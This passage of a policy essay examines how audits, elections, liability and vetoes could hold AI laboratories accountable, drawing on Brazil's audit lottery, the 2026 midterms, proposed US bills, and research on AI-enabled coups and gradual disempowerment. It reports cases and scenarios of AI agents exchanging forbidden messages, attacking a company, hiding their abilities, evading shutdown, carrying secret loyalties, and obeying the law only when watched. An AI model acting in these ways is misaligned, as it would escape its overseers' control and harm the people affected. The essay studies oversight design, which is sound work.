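Extending that protection to catastrophes would go too far. If no court could use a decision record, executives would have no legal reason to fear its contents. In aviation, the protection does not cover accidents. A laboratory's record could be treated the same way, as a source of lessons after a near miss and as evidence after a disaster. An executive deciding on a release would not know how her record would be used.

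## Scheduled reviews and elections: Brazil's audits and the new AI audit rules

A decision record is useful only if somebody reads it. Prosecutors and inquiries usually examine records after something has gone wrong, which may be too late for an irreversible decision. Audits and elections take place whether or not anyone has been harmed, and officials know they are coming. Brazil provides unusually good evidence on both because its federal government has used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit, and its mayors can serve only two consecutive terms.

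### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's federal government gives municipalities money for schools, clinics and other services, and some mayors steal part of it. In 2003 the federal comptroller's office, the CGU, began choosing municipalities to audit at random, in public drawings held alongside the national lottery. It sent 10 to 15 auditors to each one for a week or two to go through the accounts and check whether the municipality had built the school or delivered the medicine. The CGU published the reports online and sent them to prosecutors and the federal police.

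Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, treated the lottery as an experiment, since chance had decided which of the municipalities drawn in later rounds had been audited before. Auditors found about 8% less corruption in the previously audited municipalities. Each additional audit of a neighbouring municipality also reduced corruption by 7.5% where there were local media to report it.

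Mayors might have behaved better because they feared the voters or the courts, or voters might have replaced the worst of them. Avis and colleagues used a statistical model to separate these explanations and attributed 72% of the fall to fear of the courts. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the 8% comes directly from the lottery. But the courts had become a much greater threat, convicting fewer than 50 mayors of misconduct in 2004 and more than 400 in 2009. A convicted mayor could not run for office for at least five years. An audit raised the chance of legal action by 20%.

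The 8% figure understates the programme's effect, because the municipalities in the comparison group also knew that the CGU might draw them for an audit. Another experiment, by Zamboni and Litschig, came closer to isolating the effect of expecting an audit. In 2009 the CGU told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. Avis and colleagues report that the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. This is deterrence in the strict sense, because the mayors changed their behaviour before any auditor arrived.

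It is less clear that audits would have the same effect at an AI laboratory. Brazil's audits reduced corruption but had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as incomplete paperwork or badly stored medical equipment. A mayor who steals knows it and can stop, but people who manage a risk badly often think they are managing it well. The managers behind *Challenger*, the Gulf oil spill and the attack on Hugging Face were more like them than like thieves. The comparison is imperfect because the mismanagement in Brazil consisted of administrative faults that probably carried little punishment, so mayors may have known about them and not cared.

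The unpredictability of Brazil's audits may also have mattered. A mayor's chance of an audit during one term ranged from 8.6% to 26.4% depending on the state, and nobody knew how many lotteries the budget would fund. In Puerto Rico, mayors could predict the audits. Audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption there for a while, but the effect faded in later rounds. An annual audit of an AI laboratory would be as predictable as Puerto Rico's audits.

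Avis and colleagues also used their model to compare the effects of certainty and severity. Making an audit 10% more likely would reduce corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors. Making the legal consequences 10% more severe would reduce it by about 9.8%. Certainty therefore has a clear advantage only for mayors who can still run for reelection.

Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that unelected senior officials kept their jobs even after auditors had produced strong evidence of corruption.

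### Mayors in their last term

*Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) uses the audit reports to compare first-term mayors, who could run for re-election, with second-term mayors, who could not. Among municipalities in the same state that the CGU had audited at the same time, first-term mayors misappropriated 27% less. The average municipality received about $2 million of federal money, and a second-term mayor took roughly $55,000 more of it than a first-term mayor.

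Second-term mayors also differ in other ways, since they have won twice and had longer to learn the job. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared municipalities where the incumbent had barely won in 2000 with those where he had barely lost. They also compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who went on to win again. The difference remained, though they could not completely rule out that mayors get better at stealing with practice. The size of the difference is less certain, because an earlier version of the paper, *Electoral Accountability and Corruption in Local Governments* (Ferraz and Finan, 2007), estimated that last-term mayors took 57% more, while the published figure works out at about 37%.

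The difference was small in municipalities with local media or a public prosecutor. Journalists and prosecutors probably restrained last-term mayors too, so the prospect of another election mattered most in municipalities that had neither.

Voters can remove the politicians who regulate an AI laboratory, but not the laboratory's leaders. President Trump is in his second term and cannot run again, like Brazil's last-term mayors, though he may still care about his party and his successor. When an official can run again, voters judge several years of decisions in a single vote, so someone who dislikes one decision about AI may still support the official because they dislike the other candidate's tax policy more. People in other countries would also suffer in a global catastrophe, but they have no vote.

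### Voters and prevention

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, even though each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. A politician who wants votes therefore has more reason to spend on relief than on preparation.

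Later research is more encouraging. A 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, concluded that the public values preparation more than legislators think. If so, politicians could win votes by preventing disasters but don't realise it. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because people can favour preparation and still not vote on it.

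AI is probably a harder case than floods. Floods recur, so voters can compare a town that built a levee with one that didn't. A politician who prevented the first AI catastrophe would have no such comparison to show voters. If voters reward only disaster relief, elections give politicians no reason to prevent a catastrophe that would leave no survivors.

### AI in the elections of November 2026

AI was a major issue in the campaign. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with campaign advertisements about holding technology companies to account. It found only two advertisements from Democrats and their allies that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep attacking them, so it has a reason to stress the trend.

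The votes were mostly about data centres. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, quotes an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on the ballot in ten states, and that the industry won only one. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

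Local people can see a data centre, and they blame it for higher electricity bills, but a decision to publish a model's weights has no such visible presence in a town. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) calls the data-centre measures the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot. Some candidates warned about AI's dangers, but Tech Oversight acknowledges that cost of living and corruption were more common themes. There is little sign that anyone lost a seat over a particular release or a failure to pause.

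Voters also had other reasons to punish Republicans. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* describes anger about rising prices and the war in Iran.

Politicians could draw opposite lessons about the risk of regulating AI. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act. He lost a primary for Congress in June, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI campaign groups lost in November. Manny Rutinel, who had championed AI laws in Colorado's legislature, won a seat in Congress. Anthropic backs a rival group that supports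 stricter rules, so laboratories are paying to influence who will review them.

The election may affect the laboratories mainly by changing who reviews them. Senator Ed Markey joked that technology executives would have to "plant new forests" to supply the paper for subpoenas (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). An executive planning a spring release has more reason to expect a hostile hearing than she had in October, even though voters were thinking about electricity bills.

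### Who would audit the laboratories

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in July, will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Its core duties resemble California's, so auditors will presumably spend much of their time checking whether a company followed its own safety framework. They cannot veto a release. The audited company would normally pay for the audit, as it does for an audit of its accounts.

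On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, even against a company that might have broken its promise by replacing a critical auditor with a friendlier one.

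Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company permanently, with the same access as an employee. Such evaluators might have noticed in May that OpenAI's agents were exchanging forbidden messages, whereas a yearly auditor might have learned of it the following winter. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervisors, whom Anthropic cites as a model, also have independent funding and the power to give orders. A bank cannot stop its supervisors' pay if they disagree with it, and they can move from a question to a warning to an order, such as freezing a product. The laboratories have promised their evaluators neither the funding nor the power. Even if evaluators may publish what they find, their contract could contain so many exceptions that they cannot discuss the important parts.

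Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government authorise several competing private certifiers to do the reviewing under its supervision. A developer that volunteered for certification would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Under a similar plan in California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the attorney general would license the certifiers, who would report to the state each year. A certified developer would have a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A certifier could withdraw its certificate, but the developer could still release the model. If developers choose and pay their certifiers, they can shop around for a lenient one, as Weil warned.

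AB 1405, another California bill, would regulate AI auditors. Under the 2025 version, anyone conducting an AI audit required by state law would have to join a public register, and people could report an auditor's misconduct to the state. An auditor could not take a job with a company within a year of auditing it. These rules would make it harder for a laboratory to reward a favourable report with a job, but the laboratory would still be the auditor's customer.

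### Yearly audits and weekly updates

Suppose a laboratory releases a new model every two months and its auditors arrive each January. The average release waits six months for the audit, and by then the laboratory has released about three more models. If it has published the weights of one of them, the auditors can only say what it should have done. Developers make smaller changes even more often. Ball noted in 2025 that they were updating their models almost weekly, so an auditor who tested only the version in use on the day of the audit would see about one in 50 of the year's versions.

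Ball concludes that the rules should apply to the company instead of the individual model. A company's procedures change more slowly than its models, so a yearly audit of who can stop a training run, or whether managers answer written objections, would stay useful longer than an audit of one model. Such an audit could improve the next release even if it came too late for the last one, as an audit in Brazil reduced later corruption.

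Auditors could also choose at random what to inspect, which would restore some of the surprise that a fixed date removes. The CGU drew projects at random, so a mayor did not know which school the auditors would visit. Suppose a laboratory makes 200 important safety decisions in a year, ten of them badly, and auditors choose 20 at random from its decision records. They have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one bad decision. If the laboratory chooses the 20, the chance may be close to zero.

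Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it. They use the term "review debt" for starting the next model before anyone has settled the important questions about the last. A laboratory would also announce in advance which checks it must complete before its next major step. The published times would let outsiders see whether checking was falling behind, but they wouldn't show that a model is safe, since a long review can still miss the danger.

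### A reviewer who can say no

An obvious objection to all these audits is that the reviewer cannot prevent an irreversible decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control such a decision only if someone can stop it before its effects become permanent. They propose a supervisor inside each laboratory whom the chief executive cannot dismiss. The laboratories would pay the supervisors through a common fund. A supervisor could stop a training run above a set size, the release of a model above a set level of capability, or the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. Rosenbacke and colleagues first ask laboratories only to publish who already holds such powers.

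According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would let the U.S. secretary of homeland security order a company to slow down or shut off a dangerous model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally models that cost at least $100 million in computing power. Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to obey an order. Violations could cost up to $20 million a day.

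The secretary could act if a model hid its abilities, tried to evade a shutdown or escaped control, or if its conduct killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage. Most of these triggers suit a hosted model that is already running, and a shutdown order would do little about a model whose weights have been published. In July the secretary would not have known whose agents to stop until a week after the attack had ended. The duty to report incidents might have helped more, if OpenAI had recognised what its staff saw in May as an incident.

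The fine could also be too small. The invented company from the earlier sections expects to gain $5 billion from its release, so it could defy an order for 250 days before the fines equaled that gain. A real company would also have to consider what else the government might do to it.

Anthropic has been promoting a draft bill that would let the government block an AI model before release. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, citing Politico, reports that the government could do this only if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine a laboratory and its models. The laboratory could pay them as long as the payment did not affect their independence. That condition would be hard to enforce, but the power to block a release would belong to the Commerce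 Department, which would not depend on the laboratory for income.

| Scheme | Who would pay the reviewer | What the reviewer could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Normally the laboratory | Nothing, though the attorney general can seek penalties |
| White House accord | Normally the laboratory | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | No independent funding promised | Nothing |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Normally the developer | Nothing, though a certifier could withdraw its certificate |
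| Supervisor proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | All participating laboratories, through a common fund | Large training runs, releases of very capable models, and agents leaving a test environment |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The federal government | A dangerous model, including one already in use |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Possibly the laboratory, for the evaluators | A release, by decision of the Commerce Department |

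Reviewers can matter even without a veto. The 120 Brazilian municipalities changed their behaviour because they expected an audit, although the auditors could not stop a mayor from signing a contract. But the auditors' findings could lead to a prosecution, and a mayor who stole a little less did some good regardless of what other mayors did. With AI, one laboratory that ignores the threat of punishment may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Reviewers therefore most need a veto over the few decisions that could prevent any later review, and least need one over decisions that they and the laboratory can learn from.

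### The price of a veto

A reviewer with a veto will sometimes stop a harmless model. Suppose she examines 100 releases, one of which would cause a disaster. She has an 80% chance of stopping that one, but she also stops ten harmless ones, and each of those stops costs society $2 billion in lost benefits, or $20 billion in total. If the disaster would have cost $2 trillion, her veto prevents $1.6 trillion of harm on average and is clearly worth having. If the disaster would have cost $10 billion, her veto prevents only $8 billion of harm on average, and society would be better off without it.

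With these invented numbers, the veto is worthwhile only against disasters that cost more than $25 billion, which makes Anthropic's threshold of $1 billion look low. But the result depends heavily on how long a stop lasts. If the reviewer could settle each case within a few weeks, at a cost of $200 million, the veto would be worthwhile against disasters of more than $2.5 billion. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal.

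A reviewer can also fail by never using the veto. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Officials have a reason to wait, because they are blamed at once if they close a famous company and may escape blame if they don't. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that supervisors record their decisions not to act, so that someone can review those too. They would also make supervisors wait before taking a job at the laboratory they supervised. But people who understand frontier models well enough to supervise them will often have worked for a laboratory, and supervisors will still rely on the company to explain what they are looking at, much as Boeing's regulator relied on Boeing.

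A voluntary veto binds only the companies that accept it, and the first to accept would risk falling behind. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the stops on training and release take effect only once an agreed number of laboratories have signed. A company could still withdraw when a stop threatened years of work, or move the work abroad, so the researchers expect lasting supervision to require a law. Open models pose a separate problem because, once the weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

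A government veto avoids the problem of consent but gives politicians a power they could abuse. A minister could shut down a company that a rival favours, or spare a friendly one, and cite security either way. Other countries also depend on American models. Politico reported that foreign governments were already wary in July, after the White House abruptly restricted new models from American laboratories. It also reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to counter talk of an American "kill switch".

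## Whether people empowered by advanced AI would still answer to anyone

A government with a veto could stop a dangerous AI model, but someone would also need to be able to stop the government. Audits, lawsuits and vetoes all depend on a reviewing body that is still strong enough to act when the time comes, and the chance of that is *r* in the formula for the expected sanction. A catastrophe could lower *r* by wrecking the courts, and a decision about AI could lower it by making the decider too powerful to punish. Fear of dying may deter an executive from causing a disaster, but it gives her no reason to avoid becoming more powerful.

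### Fewer people to win over

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group might use AI to seize a country. Davidson, who works at the research organisation Forethought, also discusses the idea in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed help from many other people, and some of them may refuse. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, he sent soldiers to the parliament building. Many of them carried out their orders slowly, 190 legislators got inside and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours. The Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later.

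If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a plotter would have fewer people to win over. If a plot needs 100 people, each with an independent 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.6%. If AI reduces the number to ten, that chance rises to 60%. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that scholars model coups as coordination games, in which each officer tries to end up on the winning side. Hesitation can therefore spread quickly among human officers, who watch each other, but it would not spread to machines built to obey.

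AI systems could be loyal to one person openly or secretly. A head of state could order military systems to obey him personally, or a laboratory's chief executive could secretly train loyalty to himself into models that the government then buys. If those models helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

A small group might also have capabilities that nobody else had. In 2026, Anthropic thought its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release publicly, and gave selected companies access so they could find weaknesses in their own systems. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the restriction sensible. But the restriction left one company to decide who could prepare for the new attacks. The post predicts that rivals will catch up quickly, and within months OpenAI was warning about the hacking abilities of Astra.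 Rapid imitation shortens one group's advantage, but it also gives more groups the means to attack.

Someone who used AI to seize power would take a large risk himself. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that he would have to trust the AI, because he couldn't easily have people control it at the same time. A misaligned system, one with goals its makers did not intend, could keep the power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but it also makes a coup more dangerous for everyone else.

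### Elections that stop mattering

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment*, one that requires no plot. They argue that governments serve their citizens largely because they need people to work, pay taxes and staff the army. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily. If AI did most of the work, any government could fund itself by taxing a few companies' profits, and it could use AI to predict protests and break them up.

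Governments would have strong reasons to replace human officials with AI. AI officials would be cheaper and faster, would not build up power bases of their own, and might be necessary to keep up with rival states. Elections and oversight boards could survive, but politicians would rely on AI to recommend, draft and interpret laws. A legislative committee questioning a laboratory about a release might rely on evidence summarised by the laboratory's own model. The committee would still exist, but it might not count towards *r*, which includes only reviewing bodies that are able to act.

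In an interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar described an American version of this future to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi. She doesn't expect anyone to take away the vote, but parties would choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by technology companies, and the candidates would compete over handouts because nobody had a job. A small group would decide foreign policy and investment.

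Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. He thinks AI would provoke organised resistance, as power looms did among the Luddites in 1811 and 1812, and that outcomes would vary with the political system. The European Union, which has a tradition of protecting workers, might cope better than the United States. He adds that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise, and that Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over AI.

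The votes against data centres in November 2026 support him, since people noticed a change they disliked and acted on it. But the writers could strike effectively because the studios still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a time when employers and governments no longer need most people, and the Luddites' defeat offers little reassurance about how resistance would fare then. Resistance probably has its best chance early, while strikes still cost employers money.

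### The sanction shrinks with the reviewer

In the invented example, a fall in *r* from 0.8 to 0.1 cuts the expected sanction from $0.8 billion to $0.1 billion. The company would go ahead with this release in either case, because it stands to gain $5 billion.

The fall in the expected penalty matters more where the threat of punishment was deterring the company. With Weil's near-miss damages and a 10% chance of a near miss, the company expected to pay $10 billion, assuming the courts still worked after a near miss. But a company that had become too powerful to punish could ignore that award too.

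| *r* | Expected sanction for the catastrophe | Expected near-miss damages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.8 | $0.8 billion | $8 billion |
| 0.5 | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |
| 0.1 | $0.1 billion | $1 billion |

Once *r* is below 0.5, near-miss damages no longer deter the release.

Liability can even favour the more dangerous choice if the company compares only gains and sanctions. Suppose it has two projects that would each bring in $5 billion and carry the same risks. One leaves *r* at 0.8, so the company expects to pay $8 billion in near-miss damages and drops it. The other would weaken the company's reviewers by giving it so much influence over the government that *r* falls to 0.1, so the company expects to pay only $1 billion and goes ahead.

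### Rulers who forgave themselves

General Augusto Pinochet's military government in Chile issued an amnesty in April 1978 for crimes committed since its coup in September 1973. Chilean courts applied it for about two decades. Police had shot Luis Almonacid, a teacher, within days of the coup. Military judges used the amnesty to close the case in 1997, when Pinochet had been out of the presidency for seven years but still commanded the army.

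Pinochet's arrest in London in October 1998, on a Spanish warrant, weakened his position at home. Chilean judges were also finding ways around the amnesty. They reasoned that if a prisoner had disappeared and nobody had found a body, the kidnapping was still going on, so it had not ended before the amnesty's cut-off date in March 1978. In November 2004, 26 years after the decree, the Supreme Court used this reasoning to uphold the conviction of Manuel Contreras, who had run the secret police. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in Almonacid's case in 2006 that the decree had no legal effect, and Chile reopened the investigation the next year. Pinochet died in 2006 without a conviction, and Contreras died in 2015 while serving sentences of more than 500 years.

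Argentina's military rulers granted themselves an amnesty in September 1983, weeks before an election. According to *The return to democracy and the long path to combat impunity*, it covered crimes committed with a terrorist purpose between May 1973 and June 1982. The new president, Raúl Alfonsín, ordered the prosecution of the first three juntas, and Congress annulled the amnesty that December, as the human rights archive Memoria Abierta records. A civilian court tried nine commanders and, in December 1985, sentenced two to life in prison, sentenced three to shorter terms and acquitted four.

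The two amnesties differed more in how much power the rulers who granted them kept than in their wording. Pinochet still had the army's support when he left the presidency, while the Argentine junta had lost the Falklands War and much of its authority.

But Argentina's officers still had weapons. Prosecutors had brought cases against hundreds of them when Congress set a deadline for new charges in 1986. After a military uprising in 1987, Congress also exempted those who had followed orders from prosecution. Alfonsín's successor, Carlos Menem, pardoned the convicted commanders. The Supreme Court struck down the two laws only in June 2005, by seven votes to one, as Human Rights Watch's *Argentina* reports. A former police officer, Julio Simón, received 25 years in prison in 2006, and prosecutors went on to investigate nearly 1,000 people, according to the International Crimes Database's *Julio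 Simón et al. v. Public Prosecutor*.

Late trials can establish the truth and condemn what was done, but they are a weak deterrent. To someone who discounts the future at 5% a year, a sanction 26 years away counts 28% as much as an immediate one. The rulers in these cases also eventually lost power, whereas Francisco Franco ruled Spain until his death in 1975, and no court has convicted anyone of his regime's crimes.

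Both regimes depended on people who could turn against them. When Pinochet lost a referendum on his rule in 1988, he asked the other commanders for emergency powers, and they refused. The Argentine junta's secret papers show that it feared its own men might report what they had done. A ruler with an obedient AI workforce would have less to fear from refusal or exposure, particularly if he could delete the AI's logs.

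An American president could protect an AI executive without an amnesty decree like Pinochet's. He could pardon her for federal crimes before anyone charged her, as Gerald Ford pardoned Richard Nixon. The Supreme Court decided in 2024 that former presidents themselves have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for official acts. But a presidential pardon does not cover state crimes or civil claims, which is a reason to leave the states some power over AI companies.

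### The prospect of prison as a reason to hold on

The Argentine uprising suggests another problem, which is that people who expect punishment may use whatever power they have left to avoid it. The political scientist Hein Goemans studied this among wartime leaders in *War and Punishment* (2000). A democratic leader who loses a war usually loses only office, and a dictator may survive a modest defeat. Leaders of regimes in between risk prison, exile or death after even a modest defeat, so they have little to gain by settling for one. Goemans argues that this is why Germany's leaders expanded their war aims during the First World War as their prospects got worse.

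Daniel Krcmaric found a similar effect in *The Justice Dilemma* (2020). Before Pinochet's arrest, leaders responsible for atrocities were about as likely as other leaders to go into exile. Afterwards they were about six times less likely than other leaders to do so, because exile no longer protected them, and some fought on instead. But Krcmaric also found evidence that the threat of prosecution discouraged leaders from committing atrocities. Expected punishment can therefore deter some people from committing crimes while making those who still commit them harder to remove from power.

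Suppose a leader who steps down has a 50% chance of going to prison for two years, while one who tries to stay in power and fails will certainly serve 20. A leader who steps down can expect to serve one year on average, so if he cares only about avoiding prison, he will try to stay only if his chance of success is above 95%. If the sentence for those who step down rises to 16 years, the average becomes eight years, and he will try to stay if his chance of success is above 60%. AI that made success more likely would push more leaders over either threshold.

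Heavy personal liability could give an AI executive a weaker version of the same motive. She has no army, and a fine or dismissal is not worth a rebellion, so she is more likely to hide evidence, lobby for immunity or move the company abroad. The danger grows as the punishment gets more severe. Under the Sanders bill, someone who had already trained a banned system could face 20 years in prison, and would have little reason to stop and report it. If the system seemed likely to give them enough power to escape prosecution, finishing it might look like the safest course.

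The difference between the two sentences deters the leader from holding on, so a law should punish an executive who stops and confesses much less than one who carries on. Small penalties for skipping a required test also help, because they are too small to give anyone a reason to seize power to escape them.

### What powerful people would still need

For now, even the leading laboratories answer to other people. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI faced a Senate hearing, subpoenas and a lawsuit, none of which it could stop. Laboratories also need chips, electricity and staff. *Extreme power concentration* points out that even freely available models need hardware from a few companies, including Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a government could weaken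 a laboratory by blocking new supplies, without sending anyone to its data centres.

This gives power to governments and suppliers, not directly to voters. If the American government were the problem, the Netherlands and Taiwan might hesitate to stop supplying a country they rely on for defence. Researchers are a more immediate check because they can resign or talk to the press, but their leverage shrinks as AI does more of the research.

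Rivals may be the strongest check. Hadshar notes that other countries conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. A single global power would have no rivals. Even several powers might stop checking each other if AI could enforce a permanent deal to divide the world's resources, though she is unsure whether that is technically possible. Rivalry also makes it harder for any one laboratory to pause, so the competition that keeps *r* high may raise the chance of a catastrophe.

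### AI that refuses illegal orders

Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, and AI agents could do the same. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents that obey the law even when their users tell them not to. The law would give the agents duties without making them legal persons with rights. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents obey the law before giving them any official power. The timing matters because a president who already commanded a loyal AI workforce would have no reason to replace it with one that might refuse him.

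Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks existing law could accommodate such agents but doubts that developers can make them obey it reliably. An agent might follow the law during tests and break it when nobody is watching. In the attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents objected to breaking into a real company while others talked themselves into it.

Self-amnesties raise a different difficulty because they can be law when they are issued. Human judges enforced Pinochet's 1978 decree for years, and an AI agent that followed the courts' reading of the law at the time would also have closed Almonacid's case. If it had instead declared the decree void on its own authority, it would have been acting as a judge without having been appointed. A more cautious design would refuse plainly illegal orders, such as one to arrest legislators on their way to a vote,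 and leave disputed questions to an independent court. This design would fail if the ruler had already taken over the court.

The idea of law-following AI is still at an early stage. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), 32 researchers call it only a "plausibly desirable" technology.

### Safeguards that have to come first

A safeguard against a seizure of power has to be in place before the decision that confers the power, and whoever makes that decision must not be able to remove the safeguard alone. When Yoon declared martial law, South Korea's constitution already required the president to end it if a majority of legislators demanded it, a rule he would have been very unlikely to agree to that night.

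Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, and that outsiders check the models for secret loyalties. These checks could stop a laboratory from building models that are secretly loyal to it. But Hadshar points out that they could also stop a well-meaning company from secretly keeping the ability to disable its models if a government misused them. Government oversight of laboratories likewise makes a coup by a company harder but abuse by officials easier. However, a secret off switch is a poor substitute for accountability, because its owner answers to nobody for using it. A publicly known rule that models refuse illegal orders from anyone, including their makers, would restrain both companies and governments.

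Other safeguards divide control. *Extreme power concentration* suggests requiring several people to authorise important actions by AI systems, and building systems with different allegiances so that they can check each other. Davidson and his co-authors propose that armies buy AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Requiring several people to approve an action does little if the president can dismiss anyone who refuses, so at least one of them should be someone he did not appoint.

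Reviewers also need AI of their own. Hadshar wants several branches of government to have access to the best systems. If only the executive could analyse a million pages of a laboratory's logs, a legislature or court would have to accept the executive's summary. Equal access would do most to slow the gradual loss of control, in which nobody gives an order that a machine could refuse. It would not restore the leverage people lose when their work is no longer needed.

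Such rules are easiest to agree on while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Most laboratories, parties and countries would lose if one of them gained unchecked power, so each has a reason to accept limits that would bind the winner. Once one of them has a clear lead, it has much less reason to agree.
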